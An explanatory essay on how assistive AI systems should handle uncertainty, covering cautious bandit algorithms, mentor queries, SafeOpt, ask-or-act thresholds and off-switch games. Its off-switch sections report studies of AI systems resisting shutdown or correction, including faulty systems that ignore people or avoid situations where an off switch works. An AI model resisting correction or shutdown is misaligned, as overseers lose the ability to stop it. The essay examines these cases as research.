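Liaw and Plaut prove that committing blindly in the first round can lead to infinite expected regret. If the reward is 1 − L‖x‖, the regret from that round is at least L‖x‖ − 1, so the expected regret is infinite whenever the expected distance ‖x‖ is infinite.

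The expected distance can be infinite even when most situations are ordinary. In the Cauchy distribution, which Liaw and Plaut use in their simulations, half of all situations lie within distance 1, but the probability of more distant ones falls slowly. Situations at distances from 10 to 100 add about 1.5 to the expected distance, those from 100 to 1,000 add about another 1.5, and each further tenfold range adds about the same, so the total grows without limit. Abstaining for the first few rounds doesn't help, because the system learns nothing while it abstains.

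The proof needs this kind of distribution, but real situations probably can't be infinitely unfamiliar on average. In the simulations, a standard algorithm without special caution did well when situations were normally distributed, meaning extreme cases almost never occurred. The theorem is therefore a warning about settings where very unfamiliar cases turn up regularly, and a designer may not know in advance whether a user's home is one of those settings.

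Caution also fails if every situation is unfamiliar. Suppose there are 100 rounds and every situation is at distance 100. In one world, the policy works everywhere and committing always earns 1. In the other, the reward is 1 minus the distance, so committing loses 99. A system that never commits misses 100 units of reward in the first world, and one that commits even once loses at least 99 in the second. If the two worlds are equally likely, expected regret is at least 49.5 whatever the system does. In the proof, the distance always equals the number of rounds, so this lower bound grows roughly in proportion to it.

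Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works between these extremes, when at least some situations are familiar. It sets a trusted region around x = 0 with a radius of ln T, where T is the planned number of rounds, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small bins and keeps an average of the results in each. It commits in a bin until the average is so low that committing there must do harm on average, even after allowing for chance and for variation within the bin. It then abstains in that bin permanently.

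In simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, this algorithm did well in all four combinations of two distributions and two reward rules. The standard algorithm did very badly when situations followed the Cauchy distribution and the reward was 1 minus the distance. The simulations used synthetic data with a single feature, had ten runs per condition, and were intended only to illustrate the theory.

The algorithm's mistakes can still harm the user while it learns inside the trusted region. With 500,000 rounds the radius is about 13, so in the example where the reward is 1 minus the distance, one mistake can do about 12 units of harm. Committing does harm in more than nine-tenths of the region's roughly 2,000 bins, and the algorithm has to commit at least once in each harmful bin it encounters before it can rule that bin out. Liaw and Plaut aim to allow mistakes that are "bad but not catastrophic",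 so somebody has to choose a radius that separates the two for a real person.

If the policy would in fact have worked everywhere, abstaining outside the trusted region loses the help it could have given. Under the Cauchy distribution, that is about 4.8% of rounds, or around 24,000 units over the whole run. The region doesn't expand as evidence accumulates, although Liaw and Plaut suggest that a later version could let it. If one system serves many people, most of the lost help would therefore have gone to people with unusual bodies or routines, because their situations are the most likely to lie outside the region, where the algorithm avoids its worst mistakes by never helping.

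The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of features grows. Average regret per round still goes to zero for any fixed distribution, but over T rounds with n features, the part of the bound for learning inside the region grows as T^((n+1)/(n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, that part is 10,000 with one feature and about 316,000 with ten. The algorithm must also be given L and the amount of noise in the results.

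Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable, because a long enough run can make up for any fixed loss. The model therefore describes very large losses better than it describes death, which ends the run. They suggest instead studying situations that cannot be escaped.

### Asking a mentor

Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper adds a mentor. The system can ask the mentor for help in any round, and the mentor shows what they would do. The system starts with no knowledge of its environment and never observes its own rewards, so everything it learns comes from the mentor's demonstrations.

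The paper relies on an assumption called local generalization. Write μ(s, a) for the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action a in situation s, and π(s) for the mentor's action there. Then for any other situation s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

In words, if two situations are similar, what the mentor did in one is nearly as safe in the other as what the mentor would do there. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry a similar risk of cancer, so advice about one should work for the other. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) showed that in general, without extra assumptions, an algorithm either keeps asking for help in a constant share of rounds or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

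The system first has an ordinary learning algorithm propose an action. It then searches its record for a situation within a distance ε of the present one in which the mentor took that action. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor and copies the answer. It also occasionally asks at random, so that the ordinary algorithm keeps improving.

A low average risk per round can still make catastrophe likely over a long run. A system that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999 in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds. Plaut and colleagues therefore look at the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the entire run, and prove that the gap between the system's chance and the mentor's goes to zero as the planned number of rounds grows. The gap shrinks because the algorithm uses a smaller ε for longer runs, so fewer situations count as familiar and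 it asks more questions in total.

They also prove that the system's average reward per round approaches the mentor's, although the gap in total reward may keep growing. In this comparison, the system and the mentor start from the same point, and each faces the results of its own actions. If the mentor would have reached Heaven and the system is in Hell, the full difference in reward counts as regret.

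The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), so the share of rounds in which the system needs help shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, that gives:

| Features describing a situation | Share of rounds with a question, over 10,000 rounds | Over 1,000,000 rounds | How much longer the run must be to halve the share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 16 times |
| 3 | 32% | 18% | 256 times |
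| 10 | 66% | 53% | about 4.2 million times |

A feeding robot that serves 90 bites a day reaches 10,000 bites in under four months and a million in about 30 years. If it needs ten numbers to describe a mouthful and the state of the person eating it, a carer would still be answering questions about half the bites after those 30 years. That estimate uses growth rates from a worst-case proof and is not a forecast, but it shows that "gradually becoming self-sufficient" can take longer than anyone will use the device.

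Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, and reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem. They expect that giving the system examples before it starts would greatly reduce the number of questions.

### Keeping the total loss within an allowance

When single mistakes are tolerable but a long series of them isn't, a designer can limit the sum. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time. The current website is the default action. If the default earns μ₀ per round on average and the allowance is α, the algorithm must satisfy

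μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α)·μ₀·t for every round t

If the default earns 0.7 a round and the allowance is 10%, the default would earn 70 over 100 rounds and the algorithm must earn at least 63. It can lose 7 units to exploration, which is enough for ten rounds that earn nothing.

The system must first build up a budget for trying other actions. Each round of the default adds 0.07 to the budget, and a trial with no reward subtracts 0.63, so it takes nine rounds of the default to offset one such trial. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, starts each round with the action that the ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule would choose. It then calculates what the budget would be after that action, assuming that every action other than the default has the lowest average reward consistent with the data. If the budget would stay at or above zero, the algorithm takes the action. Otherwise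 it takes the default.

The lowest plausible reward for an untried action is zero, so the algorithm first tries one in round 10. It then tries new actions in about one round in ten until it has enough evidence that at least one of them has a reward above zero. Suppose the only alternative averages 0.8, which is better than the default. By the simplest formula in the paper, with a 5% chance of error, the algorithm needs 46 trials, or about 460 rounds, before the alternative's lowest plausible reward rises above zero. A busy website completes that many rounds in minutes, but someone who uses a device twice a day would spend more than seven months mostly on the worse setting.

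Wu and colleagues prove that the total never falls below the floor, with a probability the designer chooses. This protection adds regret proportional to 1/(αμ₀), so halving the allowance doubles the added regret. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. In a simulation with a default worth 0.5 and one better action worth 0.6, Conservative UCB with a 10% allowance eventually performed almost as well as the unrestricted rule. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to contextual bandits, where the default action can differ from one situation to the next.

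The guarantee protects a total, which in the example is the company's revenue, rather than each user's outcome. If 100 people each use a service once, a loss of 7 units is within the allowance even if ten of them get nothing. A separate budget for each user would prevent this, but then the system would have to start every new user on the default and couldn't use savings from other people's rounds to find something better for them. The constraint also applies to average rewards, so bad luck can push a person's actual results below the floor. Wu and colleagues have a version that covers actual results, for which the extra regret grows with 1/(αμ₀)² instead.

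### Limiting every single trial

When an algorithm chooses electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury, a bad setting can hurt. A conservative bandit may try a painful setting if enough comfortable rounds came before it. SafeOpt, an algorithm introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), suits such problems because it tries to keep every trial above a safety threshold.

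SafeOpt starts from at least one setting already known to be safe. It models the results with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth curve to noisy measurements and gives a range of plausible values at every point. The range widens with distance from the settings the algorithm has tried. The bottom of the range is called the lower confidence bound.

The algorithm takes the lower confidence bound at a setting already classified as safe and subtracts the largest possible drop between that setting and a new one. If the result is at or above the safety threshold, the new setting is classified as safe too. The condition is ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h, where ℓ(x) is the lower bound at the safe setting x, d(x, x′) is the distance to the new setting x′, L is the fastest possible rate of change and h is the threshold. A simpler variant checks only whether the new setting's own lower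 confidence bound is above the threshold.

Suppose comfort runs from 0 to 10, the safety threshold is 4, and comfort can change by at most 1 per milliamp. If comfort at 10 milliamps is at least 7, everything from 7 to 13 milliamps is safe to try. If a test at 13 milliamps then shows comfort of at least 6, the safe range extends to 15. SafeOpt considers only the safe settings that might be the best or might extend the range, and tries the one whose comfort level is most uncertain.

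This step-by-step approach protects the user but can leave them with a mediocre setting. If comfort drops below 4 between 18 and 20 milliamps and rises to 8 at 25, SafeOpt will never reach 25, because it would have to cross the painful range. Sui and colleagues promise only the best setting that the algorithm can reach safely, and they show that no algorithm under the same conditions could certify anything beyond that.

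*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) gives up some safety so that the search can jump such gaps and reach separate safe regions. It treats a setting as safe if the highest plausible value for its safety is above the threshold, so a setting can pass even when it is more likely to be unsafe than safe. That risk may be acceptable for a simulated robot, but it is hardly acceptable for a patient.

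Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data. In one test, it recommended films from a database of 943 users' ratings, with the average rating as the safety threshold. Starting from *Return of the Jedi*, which one user had given the top rating, its first four suggestions all scored above the threshold, while the fourth suggestion from an unrestricted algorithm fell below it. The other test used 351 recorded stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt rarely chose an unsafe option in either test, but no person or animal received anything it chose. The researchers also fitted the model for the spinal test to the same kind of recordings, so that model probably suited the data better than it would suit a new patient.

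The guarantee depends on making the plausible ranges wide enough, and people tend to make them too narrow. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, explain that the theoretically correct ranges are often so wide that the algorithm can't explore at all. The guarantee also depends on a limit on the complexity of the unknown curve, which is very hard to work out from prior knowledge. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation had instead used a shortcut, such as fixing the width at two, three or four standard deviations, which voids the guarantee.

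Fiedler and colleagues checked whether this matters by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on a simulated curve. It broke the safety limit in 2,862 runs, or 29%. They had set the limit only slightly below the curve's average, so unsafe settings were common, and SafeOpt might fail less often on a real device. Still, an algorithm meant to be safe with high probability shouldn't fail this often under fairly benign conditions, especially when researchers have already used versions of it for deep brain stimulation. Fiedler and colleagues propose replacements, including one that stays safe without the limit on complexity but still requires L to be known.

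### When the fallback does harm

These methods depend on a harmless fallback, whether abstaining, a default action or a known safe setting. But doing nothing can harm a person who needs to be fed or given insulin. Someone with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within a day or two.

In Liaw and Plaut's example, the reward for committing is 1 minus the distance, and the reward for abstaining is 0. If abstaining instead leaves the person 5 units worse off, committing is the better choice up to distance 6. A system that still scores abstention as 0 will learn to abstain everywhere beyond distance 1, so between distances 1 and 6 its "safe" choice does more harm than committing would. At distance 3, for example, the person loses 5 units if the system abstains and 2 if it commits.

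Unfamiliar situations may also be the ones in which a person most needs help. For example, an infection can raise a patient's need for insulin and make their readings look unusual at the same time. A pump that stopped whenever the readings looked unusual would then stop delivering insulin when the patient needed more of it.

A better fallback is often something that already works tolerably, such as a fixed insulin schedule from a clinician or a carer feeding someone with a spoon. That fits Wu and colleagues' model, in which the default has a known value. But their budget only works if going back to the default restores its usual performance. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that when actions change the situation, a bad trial may lead to a state from which even the default does poorly, so returning to it doesn't rebuild the budget. If an experimental dose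 has made someone's blood sugar dangerously low, resuming the normal schedule won't fix it, and they need sugar quickly.

When both acting and holding back can do harm, the system must estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, and weigh those estimates against the burden of asking the user. Some developers run the riskiest trials on a simulated copy of the user, which helps to the extent that the copy resembles the person.

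### When similar situations have different results

The mentor algorithm, SafeOpt and the trusted region also assume that small differences have small effects. This is reasonable for the angle of a fork, but less so for the food on it. Two spreads can look and feel almost identical to a robot when one of them contains peanuts, and for a user with an allergy the difference could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues would answer that a good description of the situation treats the two spreads as very different. They are right, but somebody has to know about the allergy to build such a description, so the system isn't discovering the danger for itself.

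The value of L causes a similar problem. If comfort in the stimulation example can change by 3 per milliamp instead of 1, the first safe step shrinks from 3 milliamps to 1. A value of L that is too high makes the user wait longer for a good setting, and one that is too low exposes them to pain. Fiedler and colleagues note that a system can't safely estimate L by experiment, because those experiments would also have to be safe. An error in L matters especially for doses, where the danger is going too high. *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) observes that an algorithm looking for the largest effect will naturally move towards the limit.

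SafeOpt also assumes that trying one setting doesn't change how the next one feels. Skin gets sore and muscles tire, so a setting that was safe in the morning may hurt by evening.

### When the mentor is wrong or absent

Plaut and colleagues allow for an imperfect mentor, but their guarantee is relative to that mentor's performance. If the mentor is a carer who often misjudges when someone is ready to swallow, the system can make the same mistakes and still meet the guarantee. They cite earlier work by Vanessa Kosoy in which a system eventually does as well as possible despite having an imperfect mentor, but that mentor must take only safe actions and sometimes take the best one.

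*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) drops the assumption that an expert's answer is correct. Its algorithm learns which answers are worth requesting and how to adjust them, and its regret bound includes the errors it makes before it has learned the adjustments. The paper assumes that one fixed rule per expert gives the best adjustment in each situation. A carer who becomes less accurate during a long night shift would fit this assumption only if the system took the hour into account.

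Asking for help also assumes that the mentor can answer in time. A carer who is asleep or in another room can't stop someone choking. Liaw and Plaut cite the difficulty of supervising every deployed system as a reason to do without a mentor. The user is always present and best judges what they like, but they may not know which actions are dangerous. For example, someone who has lost feeling in a leg can't report that an exoskeleton's strap is cutting into it.

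## When should an unsure system act, ask or do nothing?

Most wrong guesses by an assistive system do limited harm, such as an unwanted spoonful of food or a meeting in the wrong week. In these cases, a designer can compare the expected results of acting, asking and doing nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) shows how to do this with LookOut, a Microsoft program that helped people schedule meetings. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It then opened the calendar with its best guess filled in, asked whether to do so, or did nothing.

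### Deriving the thresholds

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Horvitz gives a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to each of four outcomes: the system acts or doesn't, and the user wants the action or doesn't. Write B for the benefit of a wanted action compared with doing nothing, and H for the harm of an unwanted one. The expected value of acting, compared with doing nothing, is then

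p·B − (1 − p)·H

This is positive when p is above H / (B + H). If a wanted action does 1 unit of good and an unwanted one does 4 units of harm, the system should act when p is above 0.8.

Now suppose the system can also ask, that a question burdens the user by an amount c, and that the user answers correctly and the system obeys. Asking is worth p·B − c, so it beats doing nothing when p is above c/B. Acting without asking avoids the burden c but does harm H whenever the action is unwanted, so it beats asking only when (1 − p)·H is less than c, which means p is above 1 − c/H. If c is 0.1, the system should do nothing when p is below 0.1, ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.975, and act when p is above 0.975.

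The utilities can change from moment to moment. Horvitz points out that an unwanted calendar window does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting.

In this example, an answer helps most when p is 0.8, where acting and doing nothing are equally good. The system is most uncertain at 0.5, but an answer helps less there because doing nothing is better by a wide margin. So a system that asks whatever reduces its uncertainty most may ask the wrong questions. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule of asking only when the expected improvement in the final decision exceeds a penalty for asking. On benchmark tasks such as guessing animals, diagnosing illnesses and choosing flights, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers chose the penalty, so these tests don't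 show whether a system can judge how much of a burden a question is to a particular person.

### When answering is laborious

If the burden on the user of answering is 0.5 instead of 0.1, the thresholds move to 0.5 and 0.875. The system now does nothing in many cases where it would have asked, and guesses in some others. At a burden of 0.8, the thresholds meet and the system never asks.

Suppose there are 10,000 occasions and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The loss is how much worse a system does than one that always knows what the user wants without asking.

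| Cost of an answer | Questions | Wanted actions not taken | Unwanted actions | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 8,750 | 50 | 3 | 938 |
| 0.5 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 78 | 3,438 |
| 0.5, but the system assumes 0.1 | 8,750 | 50 | 3 | 4,438 |

The person who finds answering laborious both misses wanted help and gets unwanted actions 25 times as often. The rule isn't unfair to them in the sense of ignoring their interests, because they would lose even more if the system questioned them as often as everyone else. But adjusting the thresholds removes less than a third of the extra loss. Making answers easier, for example with a single switch instead of typing, could remove much more. Researchers have directly measured the workload of questions in robot feeding.

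Users can also correct a system after it acts. If saying "undo" costs 0.2 and repairs all the damage, H falls from 4 to 0.2. A system whose questions cost 0.1 should then ask only when the probability that the user wants the action is between 0.1 and 0.5. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that takes such corrections into account. When simulated users could correct its answers, the agent asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications overall, even counting the corrections.

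On household cooking tasks, the same agent satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences without corrections. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. The study also found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications when allowed to think more, apparently because they used the extra thinking to improve their answers. The users in these tests were language models, for which answering and correcting are equally easy.

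A real person may find it hard both to answer questions and to correct mistakes. If an answer and a correction each put a burden of 0.5 on the user, the system should never ask, and should act whenever p is above one third. Near that threshold, the user has to correct about two of every three guesses.

How much a question burdens someone also depends on what else needs their attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, with separate penalties for notifying them, for their answer and for delay. An agent may do better by asking early if it can do other work while it waits. The best question to answer first depends on all the waiting questions, so no ranking that scores each agent separately is always optimal. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other reduced penalties by an average of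 18–31% compared with three standard rules. Someone who uses a feeding robot, a powered wheelchair and a phone assistant could have a similar problem if each device's questions were scheduled separately.

### Where conservative defaults come from

A new user's system needs starting values for p, B and H. These determine its conservative default, and so how much benefit the user loses when the system holds back because it is unsure. There seems to be little direct evidence about which users each kind of default fits badly, but how designers choose defaults gives some indication.

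Many defaults are population averages. LookOut's first estimates came from about 1,000 messages, and its timing came from records of how long several users read a message before they wanted help. An average suits people near it, but someone who reads slowly would get LookOut's offer of help while still reading, unless they switched on the mode that learned their own timing.

Designers usually set safety limits to protect the most vulnerable user they have in mind. A 15-milliamp cap on a nerve stimulator protects someone with sensitive skin, but someone who needs 20 milliamps to feel any effect has the discomfort of wearing the device without any benefit.

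Other systems keep to the status quo, which works for people who are already doing reasonably well but is a poor default for someone whose current arrangement is bad or whose illness is progressing. The treatment that suited a patient last year may now be too weak.

A default based on the user's stated wishes seems fairest, and LookOut let users set the utilities or the two thresholds themselves. But people often state their wishes before they know what a device can do. It is also hard to say how sure a program should be before it interrupts you. Someone who can't easily use the settings may depend on a carer's idea of what they want.

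### How a default can persist

Suppose 5% of people want a feeding robot to offer a sip of water after every bite. The robot starts with a probability of p = 0.05 that a new user wants water, which is below the threshold of 0.1 for asking, so it does nothing. Doing nothing produces no evidence about water, so p stays at 0.05. The people who want water lose 1 unit at every bite for as long as they use the robot, while the average loss across all users is 0.05 per bite. A greedy algorithm can get stuck in much the same way when it never returns to an option it has underrated.

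The thresholds above compare burdens and benefits for a single occasion. If a question has a burden of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.05 per bite, a system that considers only the next bite won't ask, even though asking is worthwhile if the answer will apply to at least three bites. A designer can avoid this by counting future occasions, but that requires predicting how long the answer will hold. Looking ahead is also hard to compute, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge that their agent looks only one step ahead.

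LookOut also had an icon that users could click whenever they wanted help. The program kept learning from whether people used the calendar after a message, so it could discover a need it had missed. This works only if users know the help exists and can reach the icon. Someone who wanted an appointment but found the calendar too laborious to open would have seemed uninterested in scheduling, so LookOut would have gathered evidence that wrongly supported the default.

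### Assistance games and the off switch

An assistance game treats the person and the system as two players working together, whereas Horvitz's rule treats the user as someone who answers questions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the game so that both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows the parameters that determine it. The system starts with a probability distribution over those parameters and updates it by watching what the person does. The person may therefore choose actions partly to teach the system. For example, they might turn their head away from tomato more obviously than they otherwise would, which takes extra effort.

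Early assistance games had about ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Exact solutions are rare, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds them for problems in which a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for repeated games in which the two players' total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. So even when the person cooperates fully, no practical method can guarantee that the losses from learning will become negligible in every such game.

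*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study when a system has reason to let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know the action's value to the person, U. It can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The last option resembles the approval prompts that some AI agents show before they act.

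*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel instead, Alice accepts in the 60% of cases where she would benefit, gaining 30 on average, and refuses in the rest, so proposing is worth 18 on average.

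Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than acting if the person always makes the right choice, and is strictly better if the action could be good or bad for them. The advantage shrinks as the system becomes more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and proposing is worth 40.5. The game has no penalty for waiting. If having to answer lowered the value to Alice by even 1 unit, Rob would do better to ask in the first case and to book without asking in the second, as Horvitz's thresholds would suggest.

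When the person sometimes makes mistakes, the advantage of deferring becomes

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

The proof assumes that the system's belief about U is normally distributed, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′ is its slope. C is the event that the person overrules the system's best guess. Deferring is worth more when the system is very unsure and the person is reliably more likely to allow better actions. It is worth less when the system has strong evidence for its guess and the person often overrules that guess anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They add that the same reasoning wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the person's ability to judge.

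### Avoiding what the designers did not foresee

A system may also be unsure because its designers never considered its present situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. Its example is a robot whose designer rewards it for reaching a target and staying off grass, but forgets that it might meet lava. A robot that followed this function literally could drive through lava. But there was no lava in training, so a function that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the robot has no basis for assuming that lava is harmless.

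The robot first works out which reward functions would have made the designer's choice a good one in the training environment, then plans for the worst of them. It doesn't plan for the average because averaging would cancel out the uncertainty. If crossing lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, the average is 0 and the robot has no reason to avoid it. The worst case is −10, so a robot that plans for the worst case goes around.

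In simulated grid worlds where 5% of the test squares were lava, robots using this method entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. The method did less well when the designer's reward function used labels from a classifier whose labels covered only the familiar kinds of ground. The robot considered only reward functions that were weighted sums of its raw sensor readings, and behaviour planned from such labels is harder to explain with a weighted sum. The studies involved no physical robots and no users.

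A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention "a giant pot of gold", which the robot would avoid as if it were lava. A feeding robot built this way might refuse to serve any dish missing from its training data. People who eat common foods would hardly notice, but someone with an unusual diet might get very little help.

The method also needs a default to compare the worst case with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried giving the robot's starting position a value of zero, which makes the robot tend to stay put when very unsure. They also tried giving zero to the average situation from training, which makes it tend to repeat familiar behaviour. The training average worked better in their tests, probably because the test worlds resembled the training world. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation, and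 think asking the designer follow-up questions will be important. For a device in someone's home, the user may be the only person who can answer.

### When the system misjudges its uncertainty

All these methods need the system to be unsure about the right things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, the person knows which, and a safe alternative is worth 1. One system in ten has a sign error that makes it read −50 as 54. The faulty systems take the action whatever the person tells them, which loses an average of 2.5 units across all games, more than the most anyone can gain. Adding an off switch that the system may choose to obey doesn't help, because a faulty system expects to gain 54 by ignoring it.

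If the off switch works regardless of the system's calculations, the person can get an average of 0.9. Carey therefore argues for an override that depends only on one small, carefully checked piece of code. This solution is incomplete, because a faulty system has a reason to avoid situations where the switch works, if it can.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when a system's model leaves out something the person cares about. When a person sometimes gives mistaken orders, a robot with a good model can serve them better than one that follows every order, because it can learn to recognize the mistakes. But if the model is missing something, the robot disobeys too often and may do worse than a purely obedient one. For example, if a feeding robot's model includes taste but not how tiring food is to chew, the robot will interpret an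 order to stop serving a favourite meat as a mistake.

Milli and colleagues suggest including more features in the robot's model than seem necessary, because in their simulations irrelevant features made the robot more obedient and didn't stop it from eventually learning. They also suggest that the robot obey for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, while it checks whether its model can explain those orders. If the model can't, the robot keeps obeying. Carey replies that a system that can detect one kind of error in its model may still resist correction when the model has another kind.

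Making a system extremely unsure also causes problems. In the off-switch game, the system was most valuable to the person when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Too much uncertainty lowered that value, especially when the system had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance, in which an overconfident system resists correction when it expects the person to make mistakes, and one that is too unsure defers so often that it is of little use.

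### When answers are unreliable

Neth's main objection is that a system may misread what the person wants. Alice might say yes to be polite, or Rob's microphone might mishear her. Suppose Rob receives the wrong answer with probability ε in the second version of the hotel example, where the value lies between −10 and 90. Proposing the hotel is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, compared with 40 for booking outright. Rob does better to book without asking if ε is above about 1.2%.

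Rob could also ask and then ignore the answer. At an error rate of 2%, Rob's best choice is to book the hotel even if Alice says "no", because her refusal is too likely to be a mistake. Alice would then have the trouble of answering a question that couldn't change Rob's decision.

This matters especially for people whose speech or movements are hard for a machine to interpret. If a system interprets most people correctly 99.5% of the time but a person with slurred speech only 95% of the time, then by this calculation it should defer to most people and overrule that person, however good their judgment is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are right that a physical disability is no reason to take away someone's off switch, but a system may do so if it can't distinguish a bad decision from a misheard one.

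When the system is really unsure, deferring to the person remains the better choice at much higher error rates. In the first version of the example, where the value lies between −40 and 60, proposing is worth 18 − 26ε, which is better than booking until the error rate ε reaches about 31%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is imperfectly rational, the system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

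One reply to Neth is that a system shouldn't always defer to someone who makes mistakes, and that it would still defer in nearly all cases. Neth answers that a single failure to defer could be irreversible, that misleading answers are common, and that overruling people is sensible only if the system started with reasonable beliefs about them. Those starting beliefs may be as hard to get right as the reward function that uncertainty was supposed to replace, so the problem of defaults returns. For the everyday devices considered here, a practical response is to reduce ε, for instance by asking for confirmation through a second channel, and to give the person a stop control that the system can't overrule.

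The person may also know too little to judge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that a system with information the person lacks sometimes does best to avoid being switched off, even if the person is perfectly rational. For example, an exoskeleton might detect that its wearer is about to fall, while the wearer notices only an unexpected push and reaches for the switch.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the deeper objection that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. Some values may have no common scale. In reply, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but argues that it must allow for incomplete preferences, where a person may be unable to rank some options. Someone who values both feeding themselves and finishing a meal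 while it is hot may accept help on Monday and refuse it on Tuesday without making a mistake on either day. A system that treats either answer as an error may settle on a fixed amount of help that the person didn't want on either day.

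## What do people bear while an assistive robot learns from them?

The thresholds for asking and acting depend on how much a question burdens the person who answers it. In *To Ask or Not To Ask*, Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024) measured that burden for robot feeding, then built a robot that accounts for it. About a million people in the United States can't eat without help, and a robot could let some of them eat without waiting for a carer.

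Picking up the food is the hard part for the robot. It has six fork movements, which combine three tilts with two rotations. A slice of banana is soft and needs a tilted fork, while a carrot needs a firm push with the tines across its length. Choosing a movement for each piece of food is a contextual bandit problem. A typical grocery store sells more than 40,000 items, so the robot will keep encountering foods it hasn't picked up before. Each failed attempt may break the food or annoy the person waiting for it. The robot can avoid some of these failures by asking the person which movement to use.

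### The workload of answering a robot

Banerjee and colleagues recruited 14 people with mobility limitations from conditions such as cerebral palsy and spinal cord injury, 89 people without them, and three occupational therapists. The therapists restricted the use of one arm to imitate the effects of a stroke. For about an hour and a half, participants answered questions online from a simulated robot, one every minute or two. They had to name a food from a list, draw a box around it, or explain why the robot had failed to pick it up. In some sessions they also added numbers or transcribed a video, because people often do something else while they eat. After each question they rated how demanding and hurried the task was and how much effort it took, and the researchers combined these ratings into a workload score.

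The average score was 0.40 for the people with mobility limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for everyone else. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was nearly 0.3. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the ratings, because people with mobility limitations rated how "mentally or physically" demanding a question was, while people without them rated only mental demand. An average over such different conditions is also a poor guide to the burden on any one person.

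### When the feeding robot asks

The robot uses an algorithm called LINUCB-QG, which builds on a version of the upper-confidence-bound rule for contextual bandits. It looks at the two fork movements with the highest estimated chances of success and calculates a worst-case gap:

G = (highest plausible success rate of the second-best movement) − (lowest plausible success rate of the best movement)

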